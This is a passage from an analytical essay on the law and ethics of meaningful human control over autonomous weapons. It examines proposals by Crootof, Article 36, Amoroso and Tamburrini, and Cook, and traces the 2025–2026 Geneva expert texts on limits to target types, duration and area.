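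Horowitz and Scharre's best defence of their method is that a kind of control that has rarely or never existed in war cannot explain what is new about autonomous weapons. This is right if a definition is meant to separate new weapons from old ones, because a test that the catapult also fails cannot do that. The defence is less convincing if the definition is meant to protect people, since a law can demand more than armies have done. The Patriot case also suggests that part of the problem is not new, since the crews who could not effectively supervise their machine were using a weapon that the Army had introduced in the 1980s.

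### The level of command

Horowitz and Scharre said their paper was not a final answer. They left open whether meaningful human control should be a new legal principle, how to ensure accountability in different situations, and whether it was the right concept at all. They also did not settle who must exercise that control. It could be the commander who sets the rules of engagement, the commander who orders a particular attack, or the people who design the weapon.

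This omission matters for the least-effort test because the reluctant army would choose whichever level took the least effort. A general who approved the rules of engagement after a long and serious meeting would have made an informed, conscious decision about the use of weapons. The army could then say that it had met the first component for every attack under those rules.

Article 36 had been asking for control over individual attacks since 2013, as the primer acknowledged. It defended that position a year after the primer, in a 2016 paper that also replaced its original list with four elements:

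- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent to its users;
- accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the place where it will operate;
- timely human judgement and action, with the potential to intervene in time;
- accountability, which extends beyond the commander to the people who produce and maintain the technology and supply the information.

The new list is closer to Horowitz and Scharre's in some ways. It covers the weapon's design as well as the operator's decision, and Article 36 accepted that nobody can predict a weapon's effects completely. Article 36 also said that the ability to intervene "may be necessary" for weapons that operate for a long time, which is milder than ICRAC's third condition.

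But Article 36 insisted that people make a legal judgement about each attack, locally, at what soldiers call the tactical level. If they judged only the broad plan, they might find a large operation lawful overall even though many of its individual attacks broke the law. Article 36 feared that autonomous weapons would encourage armies to stretch the meaning of "an attack". A commander who sends a weapon against a group of armoured vehicles in a small, familiar area can reasonably treat this as one attack. As the vehicles are spread over a larger area, the commander knows less about what is near each of them, and at some point is no longer judging a specific attack. Article 36 admitted that neither the law nor its own four elements define that point.

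Trabucco thinks it is a mistake to search for a single level. She imagines a drone that requests permission to strike a vehicle before it reaches a residential area, then fires while the operator is still deliberating and kills six noncombatants. People would ask whether the operator had control, but she would also ask about the developers who built the drone and the planner who authorised it to strike in remote areas. She does not claim that control at all these stages adds up to meaningful control.

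The loss of the F/A-18 shows why it might not. Developers had given Patriot an automatic mode, commanders had chosen to combine it with launchers on standby, and the tactical director had ordered the launchers to ready. These were all conscious human decisions about using the weapon, but none was a decision to shoot at the aircraft. Because the primer leaves open the level at which humans must exercise control, an army could cite any of the three as human control.

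## Crootof's proposal for a legal floor

In 2015, Horowitz and Scharre tried to set out what meaningful human control consists of. In 2016, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued that states could leave the phrase imprecise as long as they agreed that no interpretation may weaken the protection the law of war already gives. She calls this limit an interpretive floor. The limit is sensible, but it guards against requirements that are too strict, while the rubber-stamp objection is about requirements that are too easy to meet. Whether the floor excludes rubber stamps depends on an older rule that attackers must do everything feasible to verify their targets.

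### The cases between the poles

Crootof begins with her two clear cases, the informed approver and the human rubber stamp. She adds that the rubber stamp is probably also a "legal and moral scapegoat". A wide grey area lies between the two cases.

Crootof's example of a hard case is cyberwarfare. An attack on a computer network can unfold too fast for anyone to approve each countermeasure, and an attacker facing automated defences may need automation too. Waiting for human approval would be dangerous. She leaves open whether cyberspace should have a different standard from other kinds of warfare.

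People can also control one aspect of an attack and not another. The aspects Crootof lists are why someone becomes a target, how the attacker uses force, who or what is harmed, and when and where the harm happens. A commander who fires a SMArt 155 shell decides when and where to attack, but the shell selects the vehicle it hits. Crootof thinks lists of factors like Horowitz and Scharre's improve the debate, even though they leave states with new words to argue about.

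### The case for leaving the phrase imprecise

Crootof thinks this vagueness may be the phrase's strength. International law depends on the consent of states, which often find it easier to agree on a broad principle first and work out its content later. For example, they agreed that everyone has a right to life despite disagreeing about abortion and capital punishment. Vague rules also suit new technology because they can forbid the extremes immediately and leave room to adapt as weapons change.

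Crootof suggests adding a rule against weapons that people cannot meaningfully control, modeled on two existing rules. One forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning nobody could use them in a way that separates lawful targets from unlawful ones. The other forbids weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. Both rules settle the extreme cases and let states disagree in good faith about the rest. For example, when campaigners said anti-personnel landmines were already illegal because they were inherently indiscriminate, the United States replied that this was not true of "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves. States would work out what the new rule requires by applying it when they review their own new weapons.

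The landmine example is less encouraging than she makes it sound. The outright ban on anti-personnel mines, including smart ones, came from a separate treaty that campaigners won in 1997, not from states gradually working out what "indiscriminate" meant. The United States never joined the treaty. Before it, each government judged its own mines under the vague rule. An outsider could at least take a mine apart to see whether it switched itself off, but nobody can inspect an operator's attention that way.

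Her additional rule would also share a weakness with the American directive, because it would cover what a weapon allows its crew to do rather than how they use it. It would ban a weapon only if people were *incapable* of controlling it meaningfully.

In 2016, Crootof reported so little opposition to meaningful human control that some people thought it already bound all states as customary law. That view is hard to defend now that the American delegation has refused to accept the words "human control". Her prediction that practice would fill in the principle's content remains largely untested, because states have not yet adopted the principle.

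### What the floor protects

Crootof's floor consists of distinction, proportionality and precautions, the rules that every attack must already satisfy. She wants no interpretation of meaningful human control to conflict with these rules or take priority over them. Some authors use "floor" to mean a minimum amount of human involvement. Crootof's floor can rule out an interpretation that demands too much control, but it does not directly rule out one that demands too little.

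Crootof usually sees no conflict, because an operator with more control over a weapon is better able to take precautions. But definitions like ICRAC's require full awareness of the target area and a means of aborting the attack, and she thinks that applying such conditions to every attack would harm both soldiers and civilians.

Crootof imagines a commander who can attack a target with either a precision-guided munition or a human-piloted bomber. The pilot can watch the area and call off the attack. Once a munition has been launched from a great distance, there may be nobody who can do either, so ICRAC's conditions favour the bomber. But the munition will often be better for both sides. It keeps the attacker's troops away from danger, and its accuracy reduces the need for excessive force, which makes civilian deaths less likely. If the munition would probably kill two bystanders and the bomber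 ten, a rule requiring the bomber would probably result in eight more deaths for the sake of greater human control. Crootof concludes that states should reject any such rule.

It is less certain that the rule would conflict with the law, because lawyers disagree about how far the duty to take precautions governs the choice of weapon. Quéguiner, then a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross writing in a personal capacity, concludes in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (2006) that an army need not buy the most precise weapons on the market but must use the precise weapons it has when it practically can. On his reading, a definition that required the bomber would require the commander to break the law. But he acknowledges that most legal writers leave the choice of weapon to the attacker, as long as the civilian harm is not excessive. If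 they are right, the commander could lawfully send the bomber, and the strict definition would be unwise but would not conflict with the law.

The choice also need not be so stark, because people can still control some precise weapons after launch. Quéguiner retells a story from an April 1999 NATO briefing about a pilot who fired at an enemy radar, then noticed a church nearby and steered the weapon into the woods, where it exploded. The bomber example shows that insisting on control can lead to deaths, but not that it usually does.

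Crootof's closing sentence goes further than the rest of her argument by rejecting any definition that puts control first "at the cost of increased risk to soldiers and civilians". The three rules she names, distinction, proportionality and precautions, exist to protect civilians, not the attacker's own troops. If danger to soldiers were enough reason to reject a requirement, an army could refuse almost any human check that delayed a shot. Her floor is easier to defend if it covers only those three rules.

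### How a reflex approval passes

The reluctant army from the least-effort test could easily meet this floor by adopting State Z's reading, under which the programmers have already supplied the control. The reading adds nothing to the law, but the floor allows it because it does not undercut distinction, proportionality or precautions, all of which the army must still obey in every attack.

The light-bulb room can also pass. If the bulb lights only for enemy tanks in an empty desert, every shot hits a lawful target and harms no civilians, whether or not the person pressing the button is thinking.

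Crootof plainly does not regard this as meaningful control, but she excludes it through her judgement about the ordinary meaning of "meaningful", not through the legal floor. An army that interprets the word for itself can deny that its operators are anywhere near the bad extreme.

### The duty to verify targets

A better defense of the floor is that it includes precautions, among them a duty to check targets, so blind approval would already be illegal. Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to "do everything feasible to verify" that they are attacking military objectives. The United States and Israel have not ratified the protocol, but the American law professor Eric Talbot Jensen considers these precautions binding on all states as customary law. Jensen's *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed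 Conflict* (2020) is one of the few published responses to Crootof's article, although he quotes her on who should exercise control and does not discuss her floor.

The wording supports the reply, because the duty covers what attackers do beforehand. According to Quéguiner, the law does not impose an obligation of result, so a commander who checks properly and turns out to be wrong has not broken it. By the same logic, failing to check breaks the law even if the target turns out to be military. The shots in the desert would therefore be lawful only if somebody had good grounds for trusting the bulb. Quéguiner adds that a commander must be convinced, on all the information available, that the target is military. A commander in doubt must obtain more information, and bombing on mere suspicion is itself a violation.

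This would rule out some of the approvals that critics worry about most. Quéguiner thinks an attack on a particular person requires definite knowledge of that person's name and function. He doubts that American strikes on Iraqi leaders in 2003 were legal, because they relied partly on tracing satellite phones, and a phone can change hands. One of Lavender's reported errors arose when a phone changed hands. If Abraham's sources described the review accurately, and nobody else had checked the names, reviewers who only glanced to confirm that a target was male cannot have done everything feasible.

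The duty also addresses a common cause of civilian deaths. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) cites researchers who studied more than 2,000 incidents and attributed half of the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan to misidentification.

But the person who approves an attack need not be the one who verifies the target. Quéguiner accepts that the people who plan and decide on attacks usually depend on intelligence services and cannot be expected to have personal knowledge of the target. The treaty's negotiators disagreed about how far down the ranks the duty should apply. Switzerland feared that the words "plan or decide" would burden junior officers with responsibility that belonged to their superiors. The ICRC's 1987 commentary, which Jensen quotes, records that a very large majority wanted one provision for all situations, including close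 combat, where junior officers may have to make very serious decisions.

Jensen illustrates how armies divide this work with a scenario by the scholar Merel Ekelhof. An F-16 pilot flies to a target that a team including a lawyer has already reviewed. Bad weather hides the target, so the pilot relies on the briefing, the aircraft's computer and the bomb's guidance system, without gathering intelligence or doing legal analysis. Jensen offers this as an answer to Roff and Moyes's second premise, about the person who only presses "fire". In this scenario, people other than the pilot have exercised judgement about the target.

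Article 57 also requires the person carrying out an attack to cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. In Quéguiner's example, a tank driver has orders to destroy a bridge and sees that a crowd of fleeing civilians has taken refuge under it. The driver must at least hold fire until the civilians can leave or until someone confirms the order, and may not carry on in "wilful blindness".

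This rule protects civilians only if the operator can see relevant information, even though it seems to ban rubber-stamp approval. Nothing can become apparent to an operator who sees only a light bulb. When developers remove confusing information from a display, as in Davidovic's thought experiment, they also remove occasions when the law would have required the operator to stop.

The harder problem is whether a machine can verify a target. Suppose analysts on the floor above the light-bulb room study each target for hours before they switch on the bulb. People have then verified the target, even though the person with the button knows nothing about it. Jensen thinks replacing those analysts with software could be lawful. He reads Article 57 as requiring an analysis but not human judgement, and thinks machines may one day do the analysis at least as well as people. The ICRC holds that the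 people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks must make these judgements.

The text gives each side some support, because it places the duty on people but does not oblige them to do the checking themselves. Quéguiner allows that phone intercepts, possibly combined with voice matching and informants, could have met the duty in Iraq if they had been reliable. If Jensen is right, a reliable machine can satisfy the duty, and the human approval that follows can involve no judgement at all. The ICRC holds that a person has to judge, but its formula for AI systems requires only that their design and use "enable" combatants to make these judgements, so an army could meet it without anyone making them.

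The meaning of "feasible" is also open to argument. For targets that appear suddenly, Quéguiner accepts a faster check against criteria set in advance, as long as it still allows for practical precautions. The Cove describes an Australian commander who has ninety seconds to act on an AI recommendation without being able to audit it fully, and notes that Australia's defence AI policy of March 2026 does not yet define an operational standard. The commander might argue that ninety seconds allowed only a glance. That defence is reasonable if the target is a missile launcher about to move, but poor if it is a house that will still be there tomorrow.

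Even so, critics can apply "feasible" more easily than "meaningful", because they can name a step that the army could have taken. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored*, for example, criticises the failure of targeting algorithms to recognise protected emblems such as the red cross. Correcting that would make the machine safer without making its operator more attentive. An army can comply with much of the law on precautions in this way, because the law's purpose is to spare civilians and better software may do that.

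The campaign group Article 36 argues in *Key elements of meaningful human control* that existing law cannot guarantee human judgement over individual attacks unless states recognise that the control must be substantial. Crootof uses existing law to limit what "meaningful" can require, whereas Article 36 needs the word to stop people from interpreting that law as not requiring human judgement.

The duty to verify makes Crootof's floor more useful against rubber stamps than it first appears, because it forbids an attack that nobody has checked. But the duty does not clearly forbid rubber-stamp approval of a target that other people, or perhaps a machine, have checked well. Someone who values human control only because it protects civilians might accept that result. Asaro, who holds that the law requires human deliberation, could not accept it if software did all the checking.

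### Control without anyone to convict

Campaigners also hoped that meaningful human control would make it easier to hold somebody responsible for unlawful killings. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, argues that requiring such control would promote accountability. Crootof replies in a footnote that such control will not close the accountability gap unless international criminal law changes.

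Her reason is that a war crime requires wilful conduct. A well-trained operator with sufficient information might decide to use a well-tested weapon, which then does something nobody predicted and kills civilians unlawfully. The operator had meaningful control over the decision to use it by any ordinary standard. An investigator could identify the operator, but a court could not convict them, because they neither intended the killings nor acted recklessly.

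*War Torts* (Crootof 2016) draws on the ICRC's commentary to distinguish recklessness from negligence. A reckless person is not certain of a result but accepts that it may happen. A negligent person acts without "having his mind on the act or its consequences", which comes close to defining rubber-stamp approval. The commentary says that failing to seek precise information is culpable negligence and deserves at least disciplinary punishment, but this falls short of a war crime.

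Some rubber-stamp approvals would be criminal. An officer who knew that one name in ten on a list was wrong, and approved the whole list anyway, would look reckless. An officer who knew nothing about the error rate would be harder to convict, so an army can protect its operators from prosecution by telling them less. Their commanders may also escape liability. A commander can be liable for failing to prevent or punish a subordinate's crime, but a subordinate who was merely negligent may not have committed one.

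Jensen denies that there is an accountability gap. He reads "those who plan or decide" to include commanders at every level and the people who develop, review and approve a weapon, and he thinks administrative inquiries and sanctions can supplement criminal trials. This does not really answer Crootof, because all of these people can have duties without any of them having acted wilfully. His reply works better as an argument that criminal conviction is the wrong test of accountability, and she largely agrees with him on that point.

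Crootof's remedy is a body of law she calls "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can seek compensation. She compares autonomous weapons to the machines of the Industrial Revolution, which injured many people without anyone intending it and led courts to develop modern tort law. Under her proposal, a state would be responsible for serious violations of international humanitarian law by its autonomous weapons, even if no individual was guilty of a crime. If such a weapon mistook a cruise ship for a warship and sank it, the state would owe compensation. She argues for strict liability, so victims would not have to prove fault.

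Strict liability would avoid one of the main difficulties in the rubber-stamp objection, because nobody would have to find out what the operator was thinking. A state could not escape liability by showing that a named person had approved the target. Armies would therefore gain no legal protection from keeping a person in the room for show, and they would have a financial reason to invest in human checks that prevent unlawful deaths. Blame would also shift away from the operator, whom Crootof had called a likely scapegoat.

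But war torts would not require any human control. If software made fewer costly mistakes without an operator, states would have an incentive to remove the operator. A rich state might also treat compensation as a running cost. Creating the liability would take a treaty or something similar, and states have shown little interest in that. Crootof notes that they have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on liability for environmental damage across borders, few of which have come into force.

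### From the person to the whole system

In her 2016 article, Crootof treats human control mainly as a matter of degree. Her later work pays more attention to what the operator is there to do. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) examine laws that put people into automated decisions, from weapons to cancer diagnosis. They warn of a "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they add a person to make up for an algorithm's weakness, as if the strengths of each would simply add up. But a person and a machine working together create problems that neither has alone.

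The paper distinguishes nine roles for the person, including correcting errors, protecting the dignity of those affected, being accountable, and adding friction to slow a process down. It calls another the "warm body" role, a term Hawley also heard applied to Patriot's operators. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to state which role they intend and then regulate the whole system of people, technology and organisation, as they do for railways and nuclear reactors. The paper takes no position on which decisions people should hand over to machines, partly because Crootof and colleagues "generally can't agree with each other".

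Naming the human's role would improve a weapons treaty more than the floor does. Someone who is there to correct errors needs time, information and permission to refuse, while someone who is there only to be accountable needs little more than a name and a signature. If a treaty requires human control without stating its purpose, a reluctant army can choose the less demanding role. Naming the role would remove that choice, although somebody would still have to check that the operator could perform it. It would also mean giving up some of the imprecision that Crootof had defended, at least once states move from agreeing on a principle to applying it.

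By April 2026, after the strike on the school in Minab, Crootof was writing that ensuring a human is in the loop "is not a solution". One of her examples is the USS *Vincennes*. She says that the ship's computer had labelled the Iranian airliner as a fighter and that the crew deferred to it, despite data that contradicted the label. Kahn and colleagues had used the same incident as an example of a crew overruling a correct computer. The two accounts cannot both be right, but in either case having a human crew did not prevent the 290 deaths.

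Crootof blames the Pentagon's process for selecting targets more than its software. Starting in 2022, the department hired about 166 people and set up internal institutions to reduce civilian harm, but she says the current leadership has eliminated those posts and closed the institutions. She also renews the call for compensation, this time for wartime accidents in general. She admits that this feels like "shouting into the wind", but argues that careless leaders might find a compensation scheme harder to undermine than their own department's policy.

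## Minimum levels of control and limits on how the weapon is used

Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to state what a person in an automated system is there to do. Daniele Amoroso, a professor of international law, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of technology, had already tried to do this for weapons by proposing a minimum level of human control for different uses. Other proposals restrict the weapon by limiting how long it operates, over what area and against which targets. Compliance with such limits would be harder to fake than an "informed" decision, because it does not depend on what anybody was thinking. But governments have not agreed on any numbers, and an army might escape the limits by adding a person who presses a button.

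### Three jobs for the person

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), give the person controlling a weapon three roles. As a "fail-safe actor", the person stops a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians. As an "accountability attractor", the person could be convicted if the weapon's use broke the law. As a "moral agency enactor", the person ensures that a human makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property, including those of enemy soldiers.

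The fail-safe role depends on machines and people making different mistakes. Researchers have tricked image-recognition systems into mistaking school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. Even a weapon that made fewer mistakes than soldiers on average might therefore make some terrible ones that a person would easily have caught.

The accountability role that Amoroso and Tamburrini give human control conflicts with proposals like Crootof's war torts, under which a state would pay for unlawful harm without proof of fault. They reply that compensation repairs damage but cannot replace a criminal trial, which punishes a person and declares the conduct wrong. This is right, but it doesn't solve Crootof's problem that an operator can control a weapon and still lack the intent that a war crime requires.

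A person whose only role is to be accountable could easily become one of Elish's moral crumple zones. Amoroso and Tamburrini guard against this by requiring the person to fill all three roles in every case. Someone who presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on might be blamed, but could not notice a malfunction and would not really be deciding anything.

### Five levels and a strict default

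To turn these roles into rules, the two scholars adapt a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* (2019), number the levels from the most human control to the least:

- **L1:** a person selects the targets and starts every attack.
- **L2:** a program suggests several targets, and a person chooses among them.
- **L3:** a program selects the targets, and a person must approve them before the attack.
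- **L4:** a program selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can override it.
- **L5:** a program selects and attacks targets according to goals that people set beforehand, and nobody is involved after that.

Bare approval of a machine-chosen target is L3. The operator would usually be described as "in the loop" at L1, L2 and L3, but Amoroso and Tamburrini set their default at L1 or L2. Approval is therefore below their normal minimum, although many people regard it as what keeps a weapon under human control. Lavender, as Abraham's sources described it, would be at about L3.

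States could go below the default only by agreeing internationally on an exception for a particular kind of weapon and use. Each exception would be an if-then rule. The "if" part describes what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works, and the "then" part sets the level of control. For example, if a weapon only defends against objects such as incoming missiles, and operates in a sufficiently orderly environment, then L4 is enough. This rule would cover Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome.

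Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept L3 in two situations. In the first, people have chosen the target at the planning stage, and the operator only has to confirm that nothing has changed that would make the attack unlawful. In the second, the weapon attacks people, or objects with people inside, in a place without civilians, such as the high seas or a desert, but someone must still check whether any of the enemy are wounded or surrendering. In both, the person approving the attack has a definite question to answer, unlike the person in the light-bulb room. Neither exception would have covered Lavender in Gaza if the machine chose the names and the people approving them barely checked.

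The strict default is the best part of the proposal. State Z could not rely on its view that its programmers have already supplied the control, because anything that states had not expressly allowed would need L1 or L2. The default also prevents an army from granting itself an exception. Amoroso and Tamburrini admire the US directive for setting different levels of control for different weapons, but they point out that senior American officials can override it.

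Military powers seem unlikely to accept this soon. Amoroso and Tamburrini hoped that the chance to negotiate exceptions would reassure governments that feared for systems like Phalanx. That was a reasonable hope in 2021, but negotiating exceptions would still require those governments to ask others for permission. Russia told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that states should decide the forms and methods of control for themselves, according to a United Nations transcript.

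The scale also has a weakness under the least-effort test, because its levels describe who performs each step but not how well. A reluctant army could move from L3 to L2 by showing its operator two targets instead of one. If the operator knows nothing about either target, choosing between them is no more meaningful than approving one.

### Training and design

Amoroso and Tamburrini know that a person can exercise a power to approve or veto without thinking, so they would add duties on training and design. Soldiers would learn where a system is known or likely to fail, and how to use it without giving up their own judgement. Designers would have to make the system *interpretable*, so operators get enough information about what the machine is processing in a form people can understand, and *explainable*, so they learn why it is proposing a particular target.

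The 2019 paper illustrates interpretability by contrasting sensors that extend human senses, such as cameras, with sensors that use an algorithm to infer what an object is and report the result. An operator who sees only that result has nothing to check it against. The experiments on machine advice suggest that people resist bad advice better when they can check it, so it makes sense to require that operators see more than the inferred result.

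In 2019, Amoroso and Tamburrini thought that deep neural networks, then the most accurate image classifiers, mostly could not meet either requirement, and they concluded that weapons failing to meet them are incompatible with meaningful human control. They suggested special treatment for defensive systems that must fire faster than a person can follow. For instance, the display might colour each incoming object by how closely it resembles a known projectile, to alert the operator to anything unusual.

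These duties would at least let an operator with enough time check a target. But, like the American directive, they govern only what a system allows, so an army could still send operators targets faster than anyone could read the explanations.

### Cook's three factors

Limits on the weapon avoid this problem because they do not depend on the operator's state of mind. Adam Cook, a lawyer in the US Air Force, proposes a test of this kind in *Taming Killer Robots* (2019). He thinks autonomous weapons are not unlawful in themselves but differ enough from earlier weapons to need an additional standard. He considers meaningful human control "useless, and potentially harmful" as that standard unless it is defined further.

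Under his test, the lawyers and officials who review a new weapon would assess three factors:

- **Time:** how long could pass between the moment people lose the ability to abort or divert an attack and the last moment at which the weapon could strike.
- **Geography:** how large an area the weapon could strike in, and what kind of area it is. A wide stretch of open sea may be safer than a few city blocks.
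- **Discernment:** how well the weapon can tell targets apart, and how much it must establish before it attacks.

Reviewers would weigh the factors together, so a weapon that did badly on one or two would have to do well on the rest. An anti-personnel landmine does very badly on time, because it can wait for decades, and on discernment, because it cannot distinguish a soldier from a child or an animal. Only its location can count in its favour, for example if it lies in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. The AMRAAM, a missile that fighter pilots fire at other aircraft, does well because it flies for a few minutes, within about 100 kilometres of its launch point and thousands of feet up, and follows a target that the pilot has designated.

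Cook puts a planned American vessel for hunting submarines somewhere in between. It might spend up to 90 days at sea without human contact, probably looking for a narrow class of targets. He suggests improving its result on the test by making it check in with an operator regularly, shrinking its patrol area or narrowing its target parameters. Engineers can use the test to see what to change, which is an advantage over a standard like "informed".

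He also avoids the distinction between offensive and defensive weapons, on which Amoroso and Tamburrini's exception for systems like Phalanx partly relies. An army could call a system defensive even if it responds to a rocket launch by firing at the launcher instead of the rocket, or fires because it predicts that a launch is imminent. The word "defensive" would therefore restrict armies little, but Amoroso and Tamburrini's rule would still impose some limits because it also requires the targets to be objects and the surroundings to be orderly.

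Cook admits that his own test leaves a large grey area that states would probably exploit. He replies that the rule on proportionality is just as imprecise and that lawyers are used to weighing several factors. That is a fair answer to the complaint about vagueness, but it does not help when the lawyers work for the army that wants the weapon.

Trading one factor against another makes this worse. Anyone with a clock and a map can measure time and area, but discernment depends on tests that the army runs and may keep secret. An army that wanted its weapon to roam for 90 days could claim that the software was discerning enough to make up for the long duration. A maximum for time and area that no claim about discernment could raise would be safer.

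### Control with nobody in the loop

Cook asks whether a weapon could be under meaningful human control even with no human in the loop, if a person had set narrow enough parameters in advance. His example is a weapon that searches for one specific target that the proper authority approved before launch. His test allows this, since none of its factors requires anyone to approve or watch the attack.

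The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's definition of control, which Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss, supports the idea. A commander controls whether an outcome occurs if there is an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if the outcome would not occur without that order. By this definition, the person in the light-bulb room controls whether the weapon fires, because it fires if and only if they press the button. But they do not control whether it destroys an enemy tank, because if the bulb came on for a bus, pressing the button would destroy the bus.

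A commander might watch a column of tanks in an empty valley all morning, then launch a weapon that will attack vehicles in that valley for the next five minutes. Nobody can intervene after launch, so the weapon is off the loop. But the commander knows what is there and can decide not to attack it, and the weapon has little opportunity to hit anything else. This commander has much more control over who dies than the person pressing the button, even though that person's weapon has a human in the loop.

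Amoroso and Tamburrini object that the commander must be confident that the battlefield still matches his or her picture of it. Israel's Harpy NG can fly over an area for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars to attack, and in that time the enemy might move a radar next to a school. The objection is right about the Harpy NG. It also explains why limits on time and area matter for control as well as safety, because they keep the commander's information from going out of date.

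A rough calculation shows how much difference limits on area and duration can make. Suppose one weapon operates over one square kilometre for ten minutes and another over 100 square kilometres for nine hours. If civilians turn up unexpectedly at the same rate everywhere, 5,400 times as many will turn up in the second weapon's area while it is operating. Real civilians are not spread so evenly, but no plausible adjustment for this would make the two launch decisions equally well informed.

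Amoroso and Tamburrini generally reject L5, saying that such "boxed autonomy" is not enough for meaningful control. But they make an exception if the weapon's area and time of operation are so restricted that people can reliably trace the targeting decisions back to a human. They would also allow someone to fire a salvo at a particular line of tanks, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves, because a person chose that line.

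They consider Brimstone a borderline case and would not allow it as an exception. This British missile can search for targets inside a "kill box" drawn by its operator. It cannot loiter, so the operator needs to believe there are targets in the box, but the missile selects which ones to hit. An earlier version that worked only in this way was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and the Royal Air Force had it modified to let a person pick out the target with a laser.

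Cook and his stricter counterparts could therefore all accept some weapons with nobody in the loop after launch, and would mainly dispute how small the box has to be. They seem right to accept such weapons. But nothing in the argument ensures that the commander studied the valley. Planning software could draw the box, and a commander could approve it without looking at what was inside. A small box would then limit the harm without making the decision any more thoughtful.

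### The limits in the Geneva text

Government experts in Geneva have been working on similar limits. In an advocacy paper, the ICRC (2026) proposes prohibiting only the most unacceptable autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. The GGE on LAWS text of 18 December 2025 contains both prohibitions and regulations. It prohibits using an autonomous weapon whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law of war requires, and it lists measures through which states "should" ensure human judgement and control.

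Several of the measures limit an operation's target types, duration and geographical area, and the number of engagements the weapon can carry out on its own. Another would confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

Limiting the types of target reduces how much anyone needs to know at the moment of the strike. The ICRC distinguishes objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, from objects that are military only because of their current use. A civilian bus may be a legitimate target while it carries soldiers in the morning and a protected object by the afternoon. A weapon that attacks only tanks is much less likely to strike something that has become protected. Judging whether a person is a lawful target is harder still, because a soldier who was one at launch may be wounded or trying to surrender when the weapon arrives. The ICRC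 therefore wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people.

A cap on engagements limits the damage from an unnoticed fault. A weapon that misidentified one target in ten would make an average of five mistakes in 50 attacks. With a cap of five attacks, it would make an average of half a mistake before it had to wait for a person, who might see that something was wrong.

Under the text, states should also ensure that the weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. Otherwise, it could exceed the other limits by extending its own area or starting to treat lorries as tanks. Finally, people should be able to deactivate the weapon in a timely manner, or it should have a mechanism that automatically destroys, deactivates or neutralises it.

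### Why limits are harder to fake

A reluctant army can meet a requirement for informed decisions by keeping a file that nobody reads. But if a treaty says that a weapon may operate for no more than 30 minutes and only within two kilometres of a chosen point, the army has to build or set the weapon to stay within those limits. Paperwork cannot make a nine-hour flight comply. Even reluctant compliance therefore achieves the rule's purpose.

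Outsiders can also gather some of the evidence. Inspectors could run a weapon on a test range and see whether it shuts down at the edge of its permitted area. After an attack, residents know where the weapon struck, and often when. If it hit a house five kilometres from the chosen point, they would have evidence of a breach without access to the army's logs. Outsiders usually have no comparable evidence of what an operator was thinking.

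Outsiders can check whether a weapon stayed within its limits only if they know what those limits were, and the December text contains no numbers. Under that text, states should limit or otherwise restrict the scale of the operation, but a limit of one year, one continent and 10,000 engagements would satisfy this wording. States could therefore comply while restricting almost nothing, and if they kept their settings secret, survivors of a strike would not know whether the weapon had exceeded its limits.

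States have already agreed on a numerical limit in an earlier CCW protocol, amended in 1996, which requires remotely delivered anti-personnel mines to be built so that no more than 10% fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Autonomous weapons vary more than mines do, and the right duration for a torpedo would make no sense for an artillery shell, but drafters could set different maximums for different places and kinds of target, much like Amoroso and Tamburrini's if-then rules.

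The text also uses open-ended words again. Those responsible must be able to "adequately" anticipate and control the weapon's effects, and deactivation must be "timely". If a weapon attacks within two seconds of finding a target, a stop command that takes ten seconds to arrive is timely only if it arrives before the weapon finds one. The "and/or" in the text would also let armies use a weapon that nobody could call back, as long as it destroyed itself after nine hours.

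The rule on mission parameters could even create a new opportunity for rubber-stamp approval. It forbids significant changes "without human intervention", so a weapon could prompt its operator to approve a larger search area, and the operator could press "yes" each time. An inattentive operator could then undo the limits that were meant to make attention less important.

### From the December text to the final report

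The text changed repeatedly over the next nine months. The UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026) lists a new version from June, a draft report from 7 July, a revision from 3 September and the final report. Paragraph 36 of the July draft kept most of the limits. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the experts on 1 September, lists restrictions on scale, target type, time, space and the number of engagements. It also lists human control over changes to targets and mission parameters, and a way to deactivate the weapon.

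The July draft dropped the restriction to military objects, and the ICRC asked states to put it back. But paragraph 39 restored the requirements on predictability and explainability that the December text had lacked. The table shows what happened to the main measures.

| Measure | December 2025 | July 2026 draft | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on target types, duration, area and engagements | Yes | Yes | Probably |
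| Human control over changes to mission parameters | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Deactivation | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Use only against military objects | Yes | No | Apparently not |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | No | Yes | No |
| Ethical considerations | Yes | Yes | No |

The entries marked "probably" are inferences. The chair said when presenting the adopted report that it specified how people exercise control and contained "relevant measures", but he did not list them. Human Rights Watch complained about several cuts but did not mention the limits on targets, time and area, which suggests that these limits survived in some form. On the last evening, Turkey recorded its understanding of the paragraph on mission parameters, so that paragraph was evidently still in the text.

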